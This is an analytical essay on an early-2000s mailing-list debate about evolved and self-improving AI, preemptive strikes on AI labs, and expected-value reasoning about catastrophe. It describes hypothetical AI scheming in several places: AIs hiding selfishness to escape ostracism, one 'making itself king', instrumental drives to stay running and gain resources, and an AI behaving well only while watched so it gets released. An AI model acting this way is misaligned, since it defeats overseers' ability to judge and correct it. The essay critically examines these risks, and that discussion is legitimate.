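In each generation of breeding, the computer scores the programs on some task, deletes the worst, and copies the best with random changes. The programmer chooses the scoring rule but doesn't write the surviving programs and may not understand them. On October 6 Leitl sketched how he would do it. Each creature would be a network of simple units, with inputs from sensors, outputs to motors, and a lot of memory in between. Its genome would control how the network grew and also how the genome itself mutated, so that the population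 could get better at evolving.

Nobody designs the goals of an AI bred this way. It inherits whatever tendencies made its ancestors score well, and these may produce quite different behavior outside the test. J. R. Molloy thought breeders could deal with this by terminating any AI that showed unfriendly tendencies. Leitl answered with "derisive laughter" and two objections. The first was undecidability, the proven result that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. The second was containment. People will copy a useful AI and run it in large numbers, and sooner or later a hidden malignant tendency will show itself or a mutation will produce one.

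The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can still prove things about particular programs they wrote to be checkable. But it has some force against Molloy, because a bred program is about the hardest kind of software to check. Leitl also dismissed the hope that a clever AI would choose kindness as the intelligent option. Humans are intelligent, he wrote, and they inflict more agony than any other animal on the planet.

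Yudkowsky did not want to use evolution to build an AI. Leitl (2000) thought he was right to avoid it, since an evolved AI was "extremely unlikely to be friendly", but doubted that he could keep evolution out. An AI that spreads has to copy itself. If the copies are imperfect and resources are limited, those that spread best will become common, whatever the designers wanted. Yudkowsky objected that an AI would have no reason to split into competing kinds unless it had a drive to reproduce at its own expense. Leitl replied that selection needs no such drive.

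He was right about selection, but computers can copy far more exactly than living cells do. An AI could check every copy and delete any that differed. Similarly, Foresight's guidelines call for replicator blueprints that fail completely if they contain a single error. Leitl considered this kind of safeguard and thought it relied on too many complex assumptions. His doubt is more convincing when applied to an AI that redesigns itself, because a redesign is a deliberate change, and comparing the new version with the old one cannot show whether the change is safe.

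### The threat threshold

Samantha Atkins pointed out that replaying evolution from bacteria to human beings would take an enormous amount of computing. Leitl answered that a breeder could start with networks of simple units, but he agreed that the computing needed would still be enormous. He estimated that just finding an efficient way to mutate the programs would take a cubic foot of "computronium", hypothetical matter that computes about as efficiently as physics allows, or every machine on the internet in 15 to 20 years' time. After that, most of the computing would go to scoring. Testing whether a creature can pick up a ball thrown to it takes less than a second of the creature's own time, but testing harder skills could take hours.

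By October he had divided the work into two stages. In the first, people would use existing hardware to search for a general way of making machines act intelligently. In the second, the hardware and the program would improve together, and the AI could do this work itself. He expected runaway feedback in the second stage and wanted people to approach it "very, very carefully".

Leitl wanted no regulation below the threat threshold because he thought the first stage was harmless. He considered AI an ailing field that did not need "Turing pigs breathing down your neck as you code". He also wanted that stage's benefits, and compared ordinary human life to chipping flint in front of a cold, lousy cave.

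On October 6 Leitl roughly described his threshold. Yudkowsky would stay "below my radar screen" as long as he did not have hardware at or well above a certain level and did not intend to breed a superintelligence on it. Leitl had in mind a cabinet of about a thousand signal-processing chips that held a gigabyte of memory and drew two to five kilowatts. An ordinary phone now has several times as much memory, though it can't access all of it as quickly. Any fixed limit near that level would have covered nearly everyone within a couple of decades.

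Leitl had worked out the cabinet as advice for Hugo de Garis, who was evolving circuits to control a small robot. This was the very method Leitl warned about, but he thought using it showed that de Garis was smart, and he complained only that the hardware was puny. That was consistent with his rule, since the robot was nowhere near human scale. But a rule that leaves people alone until they cross a line requires someone to watch how close they are, and Leitl was helping de Garis get closer. As Leitl had admitted on October 3, the rule also failed to cover a worm that could gather enough computing power from the internet without its author owning any of it.

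### Why uploads seemed safer

Leitl wrote that building an AI before anyone had uploaded a human mind would be "playing Rabbi Loew", a reference to the rabbi who brings a clay golem to life in Jewish legend.

On September 29, a few hours before he wrote about nuking laboratories, Leitl distinguished two kinds of upload. An immature upload would be a detailed simulation of a person's neurons, based on a brain scan. It might be immortal, but it would otherwise be very human. It would also be slow and use a lot of power, because computers are badly suited to imitating brain chemistry, whereas an evolved AI would fit its hardware closely. A mature upload would have edited itself into a more efficient form. It would run a thousand to a million times faster than a person, and a population of such uploads could compete with evolved AIs.

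He thought uploads were safer because they would start out weak. By the time they caught up with AI, he wrote in 2001, they would be indistinguishable from it, and humanity would have escaped the threat by gradually becoming the same sort of thing. But he acknowledged that the first people to upload might not wait for the rest, "in which case we're dead meat, too". Finney had similarly argued the previous October that if one upload raced ahead of the others, the slower ones would be as helpless as flesh-and-blood people, because the fastest could take over the computers they ran on.

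Finney also asked what would happen if most people refused to upload or could not afford it. Leitl had already said that he would upload those who refused by force, erase their memory of it, and let them carry on as before in a simulated world with the option to leave. He called this "ethically iffy", which was too mild. Yudkowsky objected to the nuclear strikes mainly because they were deliberate murder, but the safe alternative would have involved seizing everyone who refused.

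Technologies have not arrived in the order Leitl expected. He thought a large project could produce realistic computer models of individual nematode worms in 10 to 15 years, and that researchers could then work up through fruit flies and mice to humans. In 2024 biologists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which is still far from a working computer copy of a person.

### Whether the loop would keep going

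Finney had argued on the list that self-improvement was an uncertain route to superintelligence. People would first have to build human-level AI themselves, which decades of work had failed to do. He questioned how much a machine with an ordinary person's ability could then contribute to a project that had taken the best minds in the field. A smarter brain would also be more complicated. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, each version would have more difficulty working out how to improve itself, and progress would gradually stop.

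A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds an amount g to an AI's ability and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1,

total gain = g / (1 − r)

If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before (r = 0.5), the AI ends up 20% better than it began, and improvement nearly stops after a few rounds. With r at 0.9, it ends up twice as good. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit in the model, though a real machine would eventually run short of some resource. Finney in effect claimed that r would fall below 1, while Leitl thought it would stay high for long enough to matter. Neither could measure it.

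Leitl answered the point about ability by arguing that the maker of a mind need not be clever enough to understand it, since evolution is "dirt stupid, yet it came up with us". This is a good reply to the claim that mediocre designers must get stuck. It does less to show that the process would be fast, because evolution took billions of years. Someone evolving an AI could use more hardware to go faster, but the supply of hardware would then limit the pace, and people might have time to notice.

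The dispute was older than the September exchange. Max More had questioned the assumption that human-level AI would lead immediately to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky answered him, Hanson and others in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, which treats the "complexity barrier" as a standard objection. Yudkowsky based his reply on the details of one seed AI design and asked sceptical readers to study them. Nobody has built that design, so nobody knows whether it would have overcome the barrier. Years later, he and Hanson continued the argument in a long blog exchange, published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" imitates the sound of a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected improvement to spread across many competing teams.

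### Whether it would be hostile, and whether anyone could tell

Finney did not think an evolved AI would necessarily want to wipe people out, since it might find them useful as tools. If it did want to wipe them out, it would still have to act in the physical world without a body, and he saw plenty of evidence from history and evolution that the more intelligent side doesn't always win.

Goertzel, whose company was developing an AI system called Webmind, was more hopeful about AI's motives. On the night of October 1 he wrote that he worried much less about an AI turning evil than about evil people using one. He argued that Internet AIs would have no built-in urge for aggression, because they would not develop among predators and prey, and that they would succeed by being useful to their human masters. Brian Atkins forwarded this to Leitl the next day, predicting that it would give him "severe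 indigestion".

Goertzel had attached part of a forthcoming book in which Webminds reproduce, compete for resources and might rewrite their own code within a decade or so. He planned to make them compassionate by programming each one to become happier when others were happy. But he admitted that a single selfish Webmind in a compassionate community could "make itself king", and that people would then introduce more selfish ones because the first had done so well. He thought a global authority that admitted only compassionate Webminds would never work, because nobody owns the internet. That left ostracism, but selfish Webminds would learn to hide the signs of selfishness.

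Philosophers have continued this argument. *The Selfish Machine* sets out the view that hunger for power is a product of natural selection, so people who expect it in AI are projecting their own biology onto machines. It then gives a reply that does not depend on evolution, called instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, gaining resources and improving one's own abilities are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might do all of them whatever its ultimate goal. Omohundro (2008) applied this reasoning to any sufficiently powerful AI that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, from neural networks to theorem provers. If he is right, avoiding evolutionary methods would not have made Yudkowsky's seed AI safe unless its goals were also right.

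Yudkowsky intended to check, using the tests he had described to Leitl. The most useful test was whether the AI stayed friendly after redesigning itself unaided, because that is the step that makes self-improvement dangerous. But passing once is weak evidence. If every redesign had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the AI's goals, the AI would have a 99% chance of passing the first time, but only a 37% chance of keeping its goals intact through a hundred redesigns.

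An AI might also behave well because it knew that its makers were watching and would release it if they approved. Yudkowsky wrote of observing "the (current) behavior of goals in the AI", which suggests that he expected to observe the goals directly. That would expose a deceptive AI, but only if people could read its internal workings.

Rogers wanted to limit an AI's computing resources, which would not require trusting it. He argued that an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, so its makers could control its growth. He expected even a restricted AI to be extraordinarily useful and to attract enough money to start moving people off the planet. He wanted to watch from "a very safe distance" when anyone removed the limits. Brian Atkins replied, correctly, that no such escape into space would happen within 20 years. Distance would not have helped much if Leitl was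 right that a superintelligence could reach the colonies.

The rest of Rogers's proposal was sensible and required no violence. Its weakness, which Leitl had pointed out to Molloy, is that a useful AI makes money, and its owner can make more by giving it more hardware.

### De Garis and the artilect war

De Garis, who ran a "brain builder" group at Utah State University, expected people to fight one another over AI before any AI attacked humans. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he coined "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a human.

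His technical case was poor. He extrapolated the shrinking of computer chips to 2020, when he expected memory to store one bit per atom, so that an object the size of an apple could hold about 10²⁴ bits. Memory chips still need far more than one atom per bit. He also claimed that a quantum computer with N bits could often perform 2ᴺ operations in the time an ordinary computer takes for one. However, a quantum computer can't simply read out all those results. Colleagues accused him of confusing computing capacity with intelligence, and he answered that scientists would eventually learn how nature builds a brain and then copy it.

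De Garis was more perceptive about politics. He predicted that people would buy robots for cleaning, teaching and company, and replace them every few years with cleverer ones, until owners noticed how quickly the machines were catching up and asked whether development should stop. Humanity would then split into "Cosmists" and "Terrans". Cosmists would regard building artilects as the destiny of the species and any limit as a "cosmic tragedy". Terrans would reply that artilects might treat people as thoughtlessly as people treat the mosquitoes they swat, and that the only way to keep the risk at zero was never to build one. De Garis thought commerce and military rivalry between the United States and China would make the research almost impossible to stop, and he expected the dispute to end in a war that killed billions.

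CYMM had cited "the 'Artilect Wars'" against Leitl in September 2000 as a warning about where his reasoning led. The warning was apt because the Terrans have adopted Leitl's rule, and in the story this starts the war. A story is not evidence that this would happen. De Garis himself belonged to both camps. He was terrified by what his work might lead to but kept going out of "religious awe".

### The view from 2026

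Leitl guessed on October 2, 2000, that the threat would not become relevant for two to three decades, or until between 2020 and 2030. His guess has held up better than most forecasts from the list. Finney had given reasons why superhuman AI might take more than 20 years, among them that nanotechnology might be late and that AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He was right to doubt the nanotechnology, but AI turned out not to need it because ordinary silicon chips improved enough.

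Leitl was wrong about the method. Engineers train today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks, by gradient descent rather than breeding them. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the computer calculates which direction to change each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers to reduce the error. It then changes them all slightly at once, whereas evolution relies on random changes. Further training rewards good answers. Because such a system first learns to imitate human writing, it starts much closer to people than Leitl's ball-catching creatures would have.

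But Leitl was right that explicit programming would not produce a powerful AI. Engineers choose the training but don't write the result, so they can't look up its goals in the code. Yudkowsky planned a seed AI that people would design and could inspect, but powerful AI has not been built that way so far. His tests are less useful as a result, because they were meant for a mind whose goals its makers could observe.

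Evolutionary methods have returned in a small role. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It made one part of the software used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. An AI therefore helped speed up the development of AI, by roughly the method Leitl described. But the saving was small, and people chose the target and the test. In the simple model above, this result gives a measured value for g, but r remains unknown.

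AI companies now use their models much more widely to write code and help run experiments, and people's share of the work is shrinking. General AI capability has also been improving faster than before. A self-sustaining loop would produce these trends, but so would other causes. Tillman (2026) thinks the likely cause of the speed-up is test-time scaling, in which a model uses more computing power while it works on a problem, mainly by writing out long chains of reasoning that developers have trained it to produce. He notes that, for at least one form of test-time scaling, performance stops improving once the model uses as much computing power on a task as it ever did in training. Such a gain comes from a new technique and more hardware, and it need not lead to another gain of the same size.

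People doing the work may also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. They took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be wary of an AI company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own work.

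Developers' safety thresholds depend on estimates of how much AI can contribute to AI research. OpenAI's rules of April 2025 defined two levels of AI self-improvement. A model would reach "High" if it had the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It would reach "Critical" if it could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024 and this pace lasted several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's rules of that year also had two levels, the lower for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher and the higher for two years' worth of average progress within one year.

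Leitl looked for the hardware and the intention to breed something on it, while the companies measure effects. An outsider can count chips before anything has gone wrong, but a threshold based on that count goes out of date, as Leitl's cabinet shows. A test based on the speed of research stays relevant longer, but only the company has the figures. OpenAI's test also requires sustained acceleration, so it is met only after the loop has been running for months. That is useful if takeoff is slow, but not if it is as fast as Vinge expected. Both approaches leave most research alone until it gets close to the threshold. At that point a company stops its own work, whereas Leitl wanted someone else to stop it with a warhead.

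None of this settles premise 2 for AI. The danger no longer depends on Leitl's evolving worm, and something like the first turns of his loop can now be measured. But nobody has shown that the loop would sustain itself without people or produce something intent on killing them. The condition about small groups has also become harder to meet. Leitl and CYMM imagined students in dormitories, but the most capable systems come from companies with vast data centres. A small group could still cause the catastrophe by stealing a finished model or by making the decision inside such a company.

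### The argument resumed

In an online debate about AI with More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More on January 9, 2026, Yudkowsky based his case largely on the change from designed minds to trained ones. According to Mindplex, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He called current language models black boxes and argued that a superintelligence built by the same methods would inevitably kill everyone. It might do so without hatred, just to use their atoms for something else, as in the old thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. This is close to the death by metabolism that Leitl had imagined in 2001.

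Other participants replied that language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which could be a "white box" that reasons openly, like a scientist. Mindplex's reviewer, who is on their side, doubted this and thought that any sufficiently complex system must be partly opaque. Using language models this way would also make people rely on machines they can't inspect during the stage that Leitl wanted them to approach with the most care.

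Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) presents More as arguing that too much caution causes existential harm of its own, and places Sandberg between More and Yudkowsky. Sandberg thought the risks were real but that layered defences might make AI safe enough. The debaters called this the "Swiss cheese" model, since every slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of failures independently, only one failure in 10,000 would get through all of them. The argument is strong for accidents but weaker for an AI clever enough to look for the holes, because the safeguards would then tend to fail together. This is why Yudkowsky demands much more.

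Someone also brought up "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The proposed answer was a "technological immune system", with vaccines against biological risks and "lawyer bots" against AI. Leitl had suggested much the same for the internet in September 2000. He wrote that only evolving, immune-like software could hold off an evolving worm, and that it could achieve a stalemate at best.

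## Unequal stakes and how sure one must be

### The comparison of errors

Nobody on the list could say how likely a runaway AI was. Leitl thought he didn't need to know, and he liked the odds, because the two possible mistakes were so unequal. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on October 1, 2000, he wrote that a mistake on his part would result in "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", while a mistake by the researchers would result in "millions of lightyears of planets full of dead people", counting aliens as people.

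This is an argument about expected loss, meaning the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a strike would kill 100 researchers and would certainly prevent the disaster, and that the disaster would kill the six billion people alive in 2000. On average, the strike then saves more lives than it costs whenever the chance of disaster is greater than

100 / 6,000,000,000 = 1 in 60 million

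A nuclear warhead would also kill the neighbours. If it killed 100,000 people, the required probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 60,000, which is still tiny. Used this way, premise 4 (that the stakes outweigh the researchers' deaths) makes premise 3 (that someone can know well enough that a project is a threat) almost unnecessary, because hardly anyone could show that a worrying project was safer than that.

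No one in the debate accepted so low a standard. Yudkowsky asked Leitl whether he was "so very, very sure" that he knew better than the people running the laboratories. Finney thought anyone considering such final actions had to be "awfully sure of yourself". Leitl himself wanted the people deciding to be "really sure", which is far more certainty than his comparison requires. Presumably he felt, as most people would, that killing on a 1-in-60,000 suspicion is monstrous, but he never said what consideration besides the number of deaths made it monstrous.

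The alien deaths added little to the argument, since six billion deaths already outweighed a hundred. Yudkowsky pointed out that if one small planet could wreck millions of light years of space, and many aliens were in range, some other species would already have done it to us. Leitl replied that the wave of destruction might be on its way, and that nobody could know in advance. He had a point, since a wave moving at almost the speed of light would give almost no warning, and nobody on a world it had already reached would be alive to discuss it. But he had no evidence for the alien victims either.

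Besides making the charge of murder, Yudkowsky objected, more importantly, that Leitl had undercounted the deaths his own approach could cause. If Leitl destroyed an AI project by mistake, the planet might be "wiped out by grey goo", presumably because the AI that could have prevented it would not exist. Leitl answered that he would also use a warhead against credible developers of grey goo, and that the odds had not moved "a single micron".

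That answer works only if someone can enforce the rule against every dangerous technology, in every country, for as long as the danger lasts. Leitl did not believe this was possible. Yudkowsky's reply also has a gap, because destroying an AI project removes a defence only if the AI would have turned out friendly. Each man expected the technology he trusted to protect people from the other technologies.

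### Finney's list

Finney's five assumptions give a way to estimate the chance of disaster from an evolved AI. (The archived message has lost its sender's name, but Samantha Atkins and Molloy both answered it as his.) In order, they are that (1) the process produces an AI, (2) it hits no bottleneck, (3) it wants to wipe out humanity, (4) it succeeds, and (5) this is bad. The first four form a chain, so one can multiply their probabilities, provided that one estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true:

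P(disaster) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Finney gave no figures, so these numbers are illustrative. If each step has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.0625, or 1 in 16. If each has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.66, so someone could find every step very likely and still have a one-in-three chance of being wrong about the whole. Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, though more vivid. Finney thought people make this mistake because their visions of the future are "so intense and detailed" that they forget how many other possibilities there are.

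Estimates for the later steps should assume that the earlier ones have happened, which is easy to forget. By step 4, the AI is already superintelligent and hostile. Molloy shared Finney's doubts about this step, remarking that Stephen Hawking was only as menacing as his electric wheelchair could make him, but such an AI may have a much better chance of succeeding than any program that either of them had seen.

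The product may also be too low because it covers only one route to disaster. As Leitl later imagined, an AI could kill people as a side effect, without wanting to wipe them out. Molloy suggested replacing the assumptions with experiments to see how a self-enhancing AI would evolve. Scientists would normally settle steps 1 to 3 that way, but Leitl wanted to prevent the decisive experiment.

Finney's reasonable doubts don't defeat Leitl's comparison on its own terms. A 1-in-16 chance of six billion deaths is an expected loss of 375 million lives. To bring the combined probability down to 1 in 60 million, Finney would have had to give each of the four steps a probability of only about 1 in 90. He believed that self-improvement might well stall, but he didn't claim that the steps were that unlikely.

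The fifth assumption concerns the size of the loss. Finney suggested that the replacement of humanity by a far more aware and intelligent mind "may not be entirely evil". Samantha Atkins asked what framework would let anyone step completely outside humanity to make that judgement. On October 9, Hanson wrote that if one thing must die for another to be born, it is not obvious which to prefer, though he conceded that it was "hard to argue against caution". Even someone who values the successor would have to weigh it against the deaths of six billion people who had not been asked whether they wished to be replaced.

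### What a strike would change

Leitl's comparison leaves out what happens after the strike. Destroying one laboratory replaces one level of risk with another, and force does more good than harm only if

(R₀ − R₁) × L > H

Here R₀ is the risk of disaster without the strike, R₁ is the risk after it, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and H is the harm the strike itself does. The figure of 1 in 60 million came from setting R₁ to zero.

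It would hardly ever be zero, because other people could take up the work. Let s be the share of the original risk that would return if these successors were exactly as careful as the people they replaced, and let m be the number of times more dangerous they are. Then

R₁ = s × m × R₀

Suppose R₀ is 0.0625, as it is when each of Finney's four steps has a probability of 0.5. If 80% of the risk returns through successors who are 1.5 times as dangerous, R₁ is 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.0625 = 0.075. The attack has then raised the risk by 0.0125. With six billion lives at stake, that means 75 million more expected deaths, in addition to everyone the warhead killed. These numbers are invented, and the next table shows how much the result depends on them.

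| Share of the risk that returns | Successors equally dangerous | 1.5 times as dangerous | Twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 6.25% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The strike lowers the risk only if s × m is less than 1, however terrible the disaster would be. Higher stakes increase the benefit of a helpful strike and the harm of a counterproductive one by the same factor. Leitl therefore could not make up for doubts about whether force works by pointing out that everyone might die.

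There are reasons to expect m to be greater than 1. Researchers who knew they would be hit with a warhead if they were discovered would hide, hurry, and stop showing their designs to critics. Yudkowsky thought that trying to impose any system of coercion on whoever built the first AI "only makes the situation worse". Samantha Atkins complained that the dead researchers "were also a large part of the hope" of humanity getting off this "mudball". But a strike might also frighten off imitators, destroy equipment that is hard to replace, or buy time for defences. Attacks on weapons programmes give some evidence about which effect is stronger, but nobody in the exchange examined them.

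Leitl knew that delay is also a choice, and he warned against "implicitly deciding by not deciding in time". In response to Finney's reasons for thinking that superhuman AI might be a long way off, he wrote that he wished he could know this, because "too much is at stake". That is a good reason to find out more, and evidence should improve as a technology gets closer. Yudkowsky had made this point in defence of his own team, but it applies equally to an attacker, who in 2000 would have been decades early by Leitl's own estimate. The argument for waiting weakens only near the end, if Joy was right that the last step could come suddenly.

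### The cost of delay

H also includes what people lose when a useful technology is delayed. The extropians felt this keenly because they hoped to live long enough for a cure for ageing. In June 2001 the list discussed remarks Robert Bradbury had made at a question-and-answer session. He had asked opponents of life-saving biotechnologies, "What if you're wrong?" and said, to loud applause, that they had the blood of billions on their hands.

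Yudkowsky (2001), in *Suppressing technologies can kill people*, predicted that the slogan would do extropians more harm than good, because most people thought of suppression as the status quo and only extropians would hear it as a risk. He preferred the sentence in his title. One of his examples was rice enriched with vitamin A, which prevents blindness in malnourished children. He wrote that anyone who suppressed it had blinded those children as surely as if they had burned their eyes out, and he compared the technology's opponents to people waving a loaded gun around.

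Bradbury took the criticism well but denied that suppression had been the status quo for most of history. He wanted somebody to compare the total years of life lost in wars with those gained from medicine, seat belts and so on. He needed that comparison to know whether the slogan should say "can" or "will". Yudkowsky answered that the history was irrelevant if people thought of "the way things are now" as the default.

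Bradbury repeated his charge in August. Samantha Atkins replied that acting too quickly could also kill billions of people, and might leave nobody to accept the blame. Bradbury (2001) wrote in *SciAm* that from his perspective "we are already 'extinct'", since he would die anyway unless someone conquered death or made cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) work. Atkins thought guilt was a poor guide in either direction and might itself be dangerous. Both were right about the possible deaths, but neither could say how many deaths from delay would balance a given risk of extinction.

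Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, compared the value of reducing existential risk with the value of settling space sooner. He supposed that about ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, so every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed.

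If Bostrom is right, losing a few decades of AI or nanotechnology to a strike would matter very little if the strike actually made extinction less likely. But by the same reasoning, a strike that raised the risk by one percentage point would be as bad as ten million years of delay. The reasoning also doesn't support a permanent halt, which would prevent space settlement altogether.

Bostrom made an exception for people who think that morality concerns those who exist now or will exist anyway, and not the creation of extra lives. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will keep dying of old age while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through this case for AI. He compared superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence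 held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33%.

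The 97% figure that has alarmed people is only the point where average life expectancy breaks even in a model with no option to wait. When Bostrom let safety work reduce the danger over time, the best delay in most cases was a few years, and longer if the starting risk was very high and safety work was slow. He also warned that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations too, but according to a note to the paper's online version, this work "might never get done".

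Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed a much longer wait, delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths a strike would cause by delaying a technology. He gives 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If the technology would have ended all of them at once, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would lead to 620 million deaths, about 7.5% of the people alive today. For someone who counts only existing people, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points to be worth it. It could not do that if the whole risk was 6.25%, even if it worked perfectly and killed nobody directly. For someone who counts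 future generations as Bostrom did in 2003, the 620 million deaths would hardly affect the result. Premise 4 therefore depends on whose lives count as well as on how many are at risk.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a 1-in-60-million chance is enough to justify a strike, one might ask whether any chance would be too small. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an absurd number of people if refused. The number is too large to write out even with all the atoms in the known universe, but a few symbols can define it. One standard way of assigning probabilities makes a claim less likely the longer its shortest description is. The stranger can make the threat enormously bigger by adding a symbol or two, so the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Multiplying the two implies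 that one should pay. Yudkowsky was sure that this was wrong but could not satisfactorily explain why.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the problem as a dialogue with modest, finite numbers. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore about 100 happy days for the one he gives up, and Pascal hands over the wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no magic powers, asks only for a pint of beer, and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's whole future.

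Several replies are available, none of them free of trouble:

- A bigger promise should be less believable. Baumann (2009), in *counting on numbers*, noticed that Bostrom's Pascal says this himself early on, when he trusts an offer of 20,000 livres much less than one of 100, and that the mugger does not object. If credibility falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. But some real dangers are large for reasons that have nothing to do with anybody's promise.
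- The possibilities may cancel out. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying could as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate, so the balance is not exact.
- Pascal may have miscalculated. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would protect him next time.
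- One can ignore any probability below some cut-off. However, a thousand laboratories might each fall just below the cut-off and still be dangerous together.

People who work to prevent catastrophes often hear that they are victims of such a mugging. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference article on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, replies that their case is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, where one ballot also has little chance of deciding an election. This is a fair defence of research or campaigning, but voting is a poor comparison for preventive action that involves killing people.

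Leitl's argument was not a Pascal's mugging if the probability was anywhere near 1 in 16, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. Such an argument becomes a mugging when it relies on the size of the stakes instead of evidence, and he came close to that when he added the aliens. Bostrom's figures for the future show how far this could go. Ten trillion lives a second for a billion years comes to about 3 × 10²⁹ lives. One chance in 10²⁰ of saving them all has an expected value of three billion lives, so a person who simply multiplied could approve of killing half of humanity in 2000 on a suspicion that no evidence could ever confirm or refute. Bostrom proposed nothing of the kind. At such odds, the reply that the possibilities cancel out is very strong, because nobody could tell whether the killing would make the good future more or less likely.

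### Precaution and flawed arguments

Leitl could have answered that nobody knows the probability of a new kind of disaster, so there is no point in multiplying it by the harm. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that when the worst case would be catastrophic, special precautions can make sense even if regulators cannot reliably judge how likely it is. He argued that people tend to neglect very large, improbable losses, and that politicians put off precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later.

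Sunstein set limits on precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he had attacked stronger versions of the precautionary principle because precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against all serious risks would forbid both acting and failing to act. His principle fits the satellites and inspections that Freitas wanted, which impose a small burden compared with the loss of the biosphere. It fits a nuclear strike badly, because the worst case of bombing a laboratory in another country is a nuclear war, which Leitl himself expected to kill billions.

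A defender of the strike could reply that extinction is worse than a war with survivors, so someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome should still attack. But if successors carry on the work, the attack doesn't rule out extinction, and the world may face a war as well as the original danger.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were considering physicists' assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. When an argument yields an extremely small probability, they pointed out, the chance that the argument itself is flawed may be much larger. If A means that the argument is sound, then

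P(disaster) = P(disaster given A) × P(A) + P(disaster given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the risk is 1 in a billion if the argument is sound and 1 in 10,000 if it is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the 1-in-a-billion figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Experts do make such errors. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. The estimate Joy reported, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, deserves the same suspicion.

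One objection is that this reasoning could make any experiment look dangerous. If a safety argument is flawed, people should fall back on what they had reason to believe before they heard it, which for most experiments is that nothing terrible will happen. Having several independent safety arguments also lowers the chance that all of them are wrong. Still, a laboratory that claimed a one-in-a-billion risk from a self-improving AI could not expect anyone to take the number literally.

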